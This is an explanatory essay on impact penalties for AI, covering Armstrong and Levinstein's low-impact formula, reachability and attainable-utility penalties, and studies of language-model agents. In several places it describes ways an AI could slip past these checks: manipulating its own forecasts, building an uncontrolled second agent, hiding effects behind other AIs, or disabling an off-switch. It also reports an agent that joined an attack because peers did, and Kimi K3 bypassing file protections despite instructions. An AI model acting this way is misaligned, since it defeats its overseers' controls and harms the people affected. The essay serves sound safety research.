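A tripwire operates outside the AI and is triggered only after a social statistic has changed. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) instead proposes building the measurements into the AI's goal through an impact penalty, a term that lowers the AI's score for changing the world beyond its task. Before acting, the AI would predict how its plan would change millions or billions of facts about the world, and it would lose points for those changes. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

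A powerful AI could carry out a harmless-sounding order in a disastrous way. It could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by destroying every cell in the patient's body. Designers could add prohibitions, but the list would have to grow as the AI found new ways to act. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in the 2016 article *low impact* that a general limit on impact might be easier. Which changes are bad depends on complicated human values, while "have few side effects" might be a simpler idea for an AI to learn.

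### The formula and its baseline

The AI tries to maximise

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much effort. Suppose instead that the AI earned a point for every paperclip, without limit. It would accept a penalty of a million points for seizing the world's steel industry if that produced two million extra paperclips. If u stops rising at a thousand paperclips, as in Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI that has made 990 can gain only ten more points.

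The baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. To define it, the designers would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares its predictions for the world if the signal arrives (X) with its predictions if the signal is blocked (¬X). The blockage can be extremely unlikely, because the probability of an event such as rain, given a blockage, doesn't depend on how often blockages happen.

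This avoids the usual search for a trend line or an unaffected group, and any difference between the two worlds can be attributed to the AI, since they differ only in whether it started. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that comparison with inaction is still common in research on side effects. But engineers who find the AI switched off will probably try to start it again. If they started a copy a minute later, the world given ¬X would soon contain the same AI, and even a takeover would count as no change. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the problem and suggest making the AI disregard such attempts, but they leave the details to other work.

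They would also seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. The box is meant to stop the mere news of the AI's existence from making the two worlds different, not to restrain the AI.

### Twenty billion questions

Every action changes everything at the level of atoms, so the AI needs a way to ignore trivial differences. Coarse-graining does this by treating two states of the world as the same if they agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables as unrelated as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The 2012 post adds the price of tickets to travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. The list can include a whole county's electricity use but not the AI's own, which would immediately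 reveal whether the AI was running.

Each possible combination of values is a cell. The penalty is the largest difference, over all cells, between the cell's probability with the AI and without it:

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

A toy version has two variables: whether the Shanghai index rises this year and whether the average air pressure in Dhaka is high. The AI's task is to make as many paperclips as it can, up to 1,000, and u is the fraction of the 1,000 that it makes. It can make 990 in a workshop, or seize several factories and be sure of making all 1,000.

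| Combination | No AI | Workshop | Seizing factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index up, pressure high | 30% | 30.1% | 5% |
| Index up, pressure low | 30% | 30.1% | 5% |
| Index down, pressure high | 20% | 19.9% | 45% |
| Index down, pressure low | 20% | 19.9% | 45% |

R is 0.001 for the workshop and 0.25 for the factories. With μ at 10, the workshop scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, seizing the factories scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and doing nothing scores 0, so the AI chooses the workshop. Neither plan affects air pressure, but the effect on the stock market alone is enough to rule out seizing the factories.

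The AI predicts these variables, so nobody has to measure them or wait for a statistical office to publish them, and there is no published figure to falsify. The definitions can be rough. For example, "the Shanghai closing numbers" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, which would be noise in a world without a stock exchange.

Using predictions also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but it didn't change the AI's forecast, so it adds nothing to R.

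The formula's penalty gets weaker as the list gets longer, although adding variables is supposed to make it stricter. Take 30 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a 50% chance. They form about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI raises the probability of every fact to 90%, the likeliest cell still has a probability of only 4%, so R is 0.04. With a thousand facts, R would be practically zero. It would approach 1 only if the AI made one exact combination nearly certain.

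In the 2012 post, Armstrong considered adding up the differences over all cells. With the 30 facts, that gives 1.98 out of a possible 2, which is suitably high. But a sum over a long list reacts to almost anything. An AI that moved the probability of each of a billion independent facts from 50% to 50.01% would also score close to 2. Correlations between real facts would reduce both problems but not remove them. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, but they don't specify one.

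### Whether anyone could later detect the AI

The paper also proposes a test that needs no list of variables. If nobody today could tell whether a particular inhabitant of nineteenth-century London had existed, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, the AI could estimate how easily an ideal reasoner could tell, 50 years later, whether the AI had ever run.

An ideal reasoner with complete data might always find some trace. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask what share of the data, drawn at random, the reasoner would need before one answer fitted at least ten times as well as the other. If each record were 1% more likely in a world with the AI, and the records were independent, it would take 232 of them to reach a ratio of ten. If each were 50% more likely, six would be enough. (The paper sets R equal to this share, which has to be a slip, because the AI would then lose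 points for being hard to detect. One minus the share would work.)

This is a much stricter test than any national statistic. An alarm on annual US suicides would usually miss 500 additional deaths, but a reasoner with every medical record, message and police report from that year might need only a small part of that data to detect them. The test's weakness is that the AI has to estimate what a far better reasoner would conclude.

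### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

An AI that changes nothing is useless, so the paper describes ways to permit the changes people want. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message to its users from the penalty. A backup system produces a random message if the AI doesn't start, and the AI compares worlds with the same message. It gains nothing by escaping or seizing resources, because those changes are still penalized. But the message itself is unrestricted, and one from a very capable AI could be dangerous.

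Another approach exempts a result, rather than the message, from the penalty. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, or a stock is picked at random if the AI doesn't start. A year later, its users announce whether the pick beat all the others. The AI has to make the world where it gave good advice resemble the world where a random pick got lucky, which happens one time in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a pump that raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway.

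They also describe a way for low-impact AIs to do something as large as deflecting an asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser and another calculates the vertical aim. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever number the AI gives, so giving the correct one has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on and give correct numbers, so the laser hits. This fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would see the other running while its goal tells it to assume the other is off.

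### Holding the variables in place

The best-known objection is that a penalty for change gives the AI a reason to control everything. Yudkowsky raised it in a comment on the 2012 post, predicting that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its side effects and force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. In the later article's example, an AI that cures cancer while trying to keep the world unchanged might kill enough people to return the death rate to its expected level, so an outside observer's tripwire on mortality would not go off.

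Paul Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, any plan with a penalty above 1 is worse than inaction. The designers therefore need a measure that penalizes massive nanotechnology by more than 1 and at least one useful plan by less than its benefit.

The discussion then turned to chaotic effects. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane in Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida as the hurricane would have. Christiano answered that the AI couldn't predict such an effect. A hurricane depends on countless small events, just as whether a million coin tosses give an odd or even number of heads depends on every toss. Turning over one coin changes the outcome, but the probability of an odd number stays at 50%.

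Another commenter gave an example of an effect that the AI could predict. Researchers ask it whether a certain computer program ever stops running, and the answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would also affect what the researchers do next. Christiano's version avoids this problem by counting only changes outside the box during the next hour, with nobody reading the answer until the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure then added anything to an AI that cared only about one hour and had its computer destroyed afterwards. Christiano was sceptical that a more generally useful version was possible.

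Armstrong proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't avoid it by taking over the world and restoring the statistics later. This removes the reward for repairing a change. It also means that once a large deviation has occurred, further changes of the same size add nothing to the penalty.

Christiano's reply is convincing for an AI that makes one decision and can safely decline to act, but weaker for one that has been at work for years. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an AI penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted has a reason to undo its earlier effects, even if people have since come to depend on them. The formula treats harmful reversals, such as taking back a cancer treatment, the same as welcome ones, such as closing a door after fetching the groceries, because both return the world to the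 baseline.

### Setting the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the designers might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

In the toy example, the AI prefers the workshop for any μ between about 0.04 and 990. But suppose that news of an AI making anything at all moved the stock market as much as seizing the factories would. R would then be 0.25 for both plans, and seizing the factories would always score 0.01 more than the workshop. The AI would seize the factories if μ were below 4 and do nothing if it were above 4, so no setting would lead it to choose the workshop. The paper accepts that this could happen in reality, because even a small achievement by such an AI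 might affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

Naiff and Goel add that people might not notice when they had left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they can't. Instead of fixing the weight, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the AI operates and obtains formal guarantees on how often the AI violates a limit. These guarantees are useful where violations are small and people can correct them, but much less reassuring if a single violation could be a takeover.

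### Control over the variables and the forecast

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over the world and then set the variables to whatever values it liked. They intend the list to catch the AI earlier, while it is still gaining power and can't yet control every variable. They expect controlling the variables to get harder quickly as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. Even 300 yes-or-no variables have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

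Commenters on the 2012 post doubted that a large number of variables would make the penalty safe. One quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so complicated that it has no *obvious* faults. Someone in the same discussion guessed that a person much more intelligent than the designers would have about a 1% chance of finding a loophole at each attempt. At one attempt every three days, that comes to about 70% within a year. Armstrong argued in defence that physical quantities such as the amount of iron in the atmosphere are far easier to define than human values, and that a small penalty is enough to deter an AI with little to gain.

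But choosing the variables still requires some human value judgments. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that finds it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. Somebody has to decide that lives matter more than orbits, and a long, varied list of variables is only more likely to include something important.

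The AI also calculates its own penalty. It would control its own forecasts, just as Argentina's government controlled the office that produced its inflation figures and so could publish false ones. If the AI altered the part of itself that makes the predictions, R could fall without any change in its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would keep that commitment when it modified itself, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

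Today's systems face a more basic obstacle. Developers train a model and hope that it learns the goal they intended, rather than writing the goal as a formula and installing it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) points out that being able to state a low-impact objective doesn't mean knowing how to train an AI to have it.

Yudkowsky suggests a more modest use, in which the AI lists the predicted effects of a plan by size and people review the largest before it acts. This would be similar to a tripwire, but based on a forecast instead of a published figure. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. One comment on the article imagines ten reviewers who can each make four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. Together they could check 440 effects a day, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the list.

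### Many low-impact AIs

Because each AI judges only its own effect, many AIs could have a large combined impact while each stays within its limit. Suppose a thousand AI systems each put 420 Americans out of work. Each would predict a rise in unemployment of only about 0.00025 percentage points. Together they would put 420,000 people out of work, about the smallest effect that the unemployment alarm in the opening example could reliably detect.

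AIs can also hide one another's effects. Two AIs might share a task that either would finish if the other stopped. Each compares the world with one in which it does nothing, finds that the other would have done the same work, and concludes that its own impact is almost zero. Yudkowsky's article credits Armstrong with noticing this problem. An AI could even create this situation itself by building a backup. The asteroid plan deliberately exploits the same kind of gap.

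Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they do. This should work for the backup case, because an AI that ignored its partner would count the whole task as its own impact. But it doesn't stop small separate effects from adding up, because each of the thousand systems would still count only 420 lost jobs. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch and would prefer a proof that no similar problems remain.

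Later work has not solved this problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observed that existing methods dealt with a single AI, and that extending them to several would require knowing how each AI's actions affect the others. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the problem is general, because systems that each behave as intended can still do harm through competition and feedback between them. Großmann also quotes an OpenAI agent that took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue".

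That agent had no impact penalty. If it had been scored against a world in which it alone stayed out, the penalty might have been very small, because other agents were already attacking. A shared limit for all the agents would avoid this, but someone would have to add up their effects, and no single developer could do that across rival companies.

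## Reachability and attainable-utility penalties compared with outside alarms

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty requires someone to choose a list of variables, and that person may overlook some, for example by listing vases but not carpets. Later researchers tried to do without a list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue that such lists take a lot of human work and are unlikely to suit complex and varied environments.

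*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that introduced an alternative, objects to penalising effects on the world at all. An agent penalised for every change, including those other people cause, has a reason to stop those people from acting. If it is penalised only for its own effects, it has a reason to get others to cause them instead. The two best-known later penalties therefore measure what the agent could still do after an action. Breaking a vase permanently removes some of the agent's options, whereas moving a chair leaves nearly all of them open.

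### Relative reachability

A simple version would penalise an agent whenever it could no longer return to an earlier state of the world. But the agent would then pay the full penalty for breaking one vase and nothing more for breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach. First they define how reachable state y is from state x:

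R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the plans the agent could follow. The number γ is at most 1. If it is below 1, states that take longer to reach count as less reachable. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b:

d(x; b) = (1/n) Σ max{R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0}

The sum covers all n possible states s, and the maximum with 0 means only losses count. The agent then maximises its task reward minus βd, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

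In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of six squares, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. The robot starts on A and earns 10 points for reaching C, minus 1 for each step. A vase stands on B. The direct route takes two steps and scores 8 but breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes four steps and scores 6.

This small world has 11 states. The vase is intact in five, because the robot can't stand on B without breaking it, and broken in the other six. With γ at 1, the robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is intact but only six afterwards, so the penalty for breaking it is 5/11, or about 0.45. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, the direct route's score falls to about 3.5 and the robot takes the detour. The direct route would still beat standing still, which scores 0. This is deliberate, because some tasks require damage, such as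 breaking eggs for an omelette.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is easy with 11 and hopeless for a city. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the states with a set of extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it loses points for changing how well it could pursue them:

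penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Dividing by the total attainable score keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the designers score the goals.

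Suppose the robot on the grid has three extra goals: standing on E, standing on F, and standing on D with the vase intact. Each goal is worth 1 point if the robot can still achieve it. Doing nothing keeps all three possible, while breaking the vase rules out the third, so the scaled penalty is 1/3. With λ at 10, the direct route scores 4.7, and the robot again takes the detour.

Unlike relative reachability, the attainable-utility penalty counts gains as well as losses. If somebody is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any of the three goals. Disabling the switch would keep all three achievable, a change of 3 points before scaling. Relative reachability would impose no penalty, because no state becomes harder to reach. Counting gains discourages an agent from resisting shutdown or acquiring power, but as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it also increases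 the penalty for welcome changes.

### Three baselines

Both measures need a baseline, and a badly chosen one can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. One of Krakovna and colleagues' tests shows this with a baseline set to the world as the agent found it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish away. The Sahm rule's baseline has the same weakness.

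Armstrong and Levinstein used a version of the inaction baseline, the world in which the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But the agent may undo its own work under this baseline. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a continuing deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

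Both research teams preferred the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. But comparing outcomes just one step later misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the results.

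This baseline fails where doing nothing would be disastrous. If an AI driving along a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee, so the AI receives no penalty for spilling it while driving. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody would have to define such a default for every task.

A stepwise baseline updates as events unfold, as the yearly suicide alarm's baseline does. But the penalty has no threshold that a slow change could stay below, so each small step adds to the agent's total penalty.

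### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on small grids, scoring behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (best possible). In the sushi test, agents scored 0.8 without a penalty and 0 with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline. In the vase test, they scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with the inaction baseline and γ below 1. The penalty helped most in a third test, in which the shortest route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Agents there scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability.

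These scores are somewhat better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and test and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Developers who need a penalty generally can't choose β this way, because they can't calculate that score for a real task.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests, some of them similar. "Pass" means that the agent achieved the best available outcome.

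| Agent | Box in corner | Hitting a person | Disabling off-switch | Putting vase back | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
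| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains, so the table mostly compares design choices. Their most surprising finding was that the extra goals could be random. They normally used 30, but five were enough. Random goals work because goals overlap. For example, a box stuck in a corner gets in the way of almost any goal that involves the box.

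The winning agent also had a perfect model of its grid and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, failed the off-switch test because it couldn't predict the delayed effect of disabling the switch. When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal square ended the episode and with it every extra goal.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that early methods were generally limited to grids simple enough for an agent to keep a table of values. SafeLife, a harder test, builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, so one small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, said that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

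A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks. With just one random extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though its performance fell modestly. But SafeLife is a computer game with fixed rules, and no people or companies in it react to what the agent does.

### Penalties for language-model agents

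Little of the work on language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 uses either penalty directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly measured side effects during evaluation instead. The paper's own experiments with small models suggest that punishing bad actions in training may not be the best approach, since adding examples of what not to do brought no improvement over good examples alone.

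*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes closest to attainable utility. Nobody can calculate Qᵢ for a language model that edits files or sends emails, so the method asks several other models to score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. After each action, the method adjusts the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

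Here ℓ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.1 and α is 0.15, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.085 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

In a text adventure that tests ethical behaviour, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned 54.0 points. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned 55.5 points, though the difference in score was well within the noise. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2%, but the score also fell, to 39.5. The overseers judged named qualities such as honesty and fairness, so the method again relies on the human value judgements that random goals were meant to avoid.

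In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) extends the attainable-utility penalty to an agent that can't observe everything around it. Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five goals, below obeying people, preserving the off-switch and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The result is mathematical, and Nayebi accepts that developers would still have to train a model to learn the five goals accurately.

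*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between a penalty and an outside signal. Two agents worked on separate tasks in shared software. One often needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the reviewer who should have approved it was unavailable. The owner could make the change as a favour, but the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed. The researchers separately tested penalising harmful favours and sending the agents error reports after the damage was done. The last column is the product of the first two.

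| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Error report listing recent edits | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Error report naming the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty and the more precise report reduced harm about equally, but agents with the report helped each other more. With 200 tasks per condition, the differences among the three interventions in how often favours did harm could be due to chance, but the improvement over no intervention is too large to be. The reports could work only because the agents faced ten similar tasks in a row and could learn from the first broken service, so they would be useless against a harm that happens once. The penalty covered only one kind of damage, which the researchers already knew how to measure, so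 the experiment doesn't test a general impact measure.

Developers of coding agents rely more on instructions, permissions and tools. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls by how fully later calls could undo them. This resembles reachability, but the score is not part of the agent's goal. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Do, Nguyen and colleagues used guidelines and purpose-built tools to reduce unrequested changes and similar misbehaviour by 52% in one agent framework and 32% in another.

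Instructions can be fragile, though. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four agents given the same request to tidy up, three of which deleted an old settings file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in this benchmark Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when it did not.

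In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) let three recent models continue real coding sessions. Average overreach was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. But one model, Kimi K3, kept bypassing file protections even after its instructions explicitly forbade it. A penalty in the model's goal might be harder to ignore than a sentence in a prompt, but nobody has shown this for a model like Kimi K3.

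### Penalties and tripwires point by point

| | Impact penalty | Tripwire on a social statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before each action | After the effect has reached the data |
| Who computes it | The agent, or models overseeing it | Statistical offices or outside researchers |
| Baseline | A simulated world without the action | Past figures or an unaffected group |
| Coverage | One agent | All AI systems combined |
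| Developers' cooperation | Essential | Rarely needed to detect a change, often needed to explain it |
| Typical failures | Wrong forecasts, loopholes in the measure | Late, missed or false alarms, falsified figures |

Timing is the best argument for a penalty. The alarm on American suicides would have sounded only after about 3,500 additional deaths, which no response could have reversed. A penalty could in principle stop an agent before the first death, and it also avoids the attribution problem.

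Reachability and attainable-utility penalties rely on the agent's own model of the world. If that model omits how the agent's advice affects a desperate teenager, the agent predicts no effect and receives no penalty. If the teenager dies, a hospital records the death whether or not any AI foresaw it. Penalties are therefore least reliable for influence that nobody intended or expected, which is the kind outside alarms are meant to detect.

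Penalties based on the agent's own abilities have a further loophole. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent could build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the second could gain a great deal of power without changing what the first can do. The first agent's penalty would then be small. An outside alarm doesn't have this loophole, because unemployment or prices would respond to either agent.

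Much social influence also comes from products that work as intended. A chatbot that polishes one abstract leaves everyone's options almost unchanged, so neither a reachability penalty nor an attainable-utility penalty would have slowed the spread of "delve" through scientific papers. Word counts did reveal that spread. A penalty strict enough to prevent it would have made the chatbot useless for editing.

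Companies also have a commercial reason to weaken penalties. In the experiment with shared software, the penalty reduced the share of tasks that the agent asking for help completed from 77.5% to 70.5%. A company whose competitors' agents complete those extra tasks will be tempted to lower the penalty's weight or drop it, and outsiders might not notice. An outside alarm still covers that company's product, though it may be unable to distinguish it from competitors' products.

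### One pricing agent under both

Suppose a chain asks an AI agent to raise profits at its 300 petrol stations. The agent can raise, hold or cut each price every hour. It gradually learns to match rivals' cuts so quickly that they stop cutting, as pricing software seems to have done in Germany.

Relative reachability with γ at 1 would hardly restrain the agent. The agent can reverse any price change an hour later, so raising a price leaves almost every state reachable. Drivers don't get their money back, but the penalty includes that loss only if the designers put drivers' bank balances in the description of the world.

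The attainable-utility penalty would depend on the extra goals. If one of those goals were to keep local fuel bills low, the agent would incur a penalty for raising prices. But the penalty ignores the direction of a change, so a price cut that lowered bills by the same amount would incur the same penalty. With a stepwise baseline, leaving prices unchanged incurs no penalty. The agent would therefore have a reason to keep prices high once they were high.

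The inaction baseline does better here. Suppose a town has two stations and both use such software. Each agent's baseline is a world in which only its rival has an agent, and margins there would stay normal, as they did in Germany. Each agent would therefore count the whole increase as its own impact, if the designers measured drivers' costs and the agent could predict them. Predicting them would be difficult because the effect built up slowly in Germany.

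Now suppose a competition authority compares the chain's margins every half-year with those at stations without such software, and an alarm leads to an inspection. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.5 cents a litre, a threshold of 0.82 cents gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If margins rise as they did in German two-station markets, by 0.6 cents in the first half-year and 1.2 in the second, the chance of an alarm is about 33% at the first check and 78% at the second.

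If each station sells 3 million litres a year, drivers will have paid about €2.7 million extra by the first check and €8.1 million by the second, before tax. The alarm would at least point to the right chain, because the authority compared users of the software with non-users. That comparison depends on the chain or its supplier disclosing who uses the software. If every station in the country adopted similar agents, there would be no comparison group, and the authority would have to use older data or foreign prices instead.

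The penalty could have saved drivers the whole €8.1 million, but only with the right baseline, the right extra goals and an accurate forecast. The alarm needs none of these and would probably go off within a year. That delay is tolerable when a company can compensate people for the harm, but it would not be if the agent were setting doses in a hospital.

### Using both together

Penalties and outside alarms can be combined by using outside data to set the penalty's weight. The adjustment rule for λ does this with observed harm, but it works best when the harm is visible immediately. If feedback arrives D steps late, the guaranteed limit on the average rate of harm over T steps is higher by D/T. An agent that sets prices hourly and receives market data six months late has a D of about 4,380. With a target of 5%, the guaranteed limit would be 55% after a year, or 8,760 steps, and still 10%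 after ten years. Official statistics are too slow to steer such an agent closely, though a regulator could still use them for an occasional large correction.

A shared penalty weight, λ, could address small effects that add up across many agents. If a national figure crossed its threshold, a regulator could require every agent in that market to use a higher λ, without first proving which one was responsible. This would work like a pollution tax that rises with total emissions. It would be unfair to operators whose agents had done no harm, and it would have no effect on agents that carried no penalty.

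A more practical combination is to check the agents' forecasts against the statistics. To calculate an impact penalty based on prices, the pricing agent has to predict how its actions will affect them, and its operator could keep those predictions. If the agent forecast a rise of 0.1 cents a litre and station data later showed a rise of 1.2 cents, the inspector would know that the agent's model was wrong or had left out the effect of other agents. Adding up the forecasts from all the chains would help the inspector tell which. The companies would have to cooperate, but a half-year delay matters much less for an audit than for an emergency stop.
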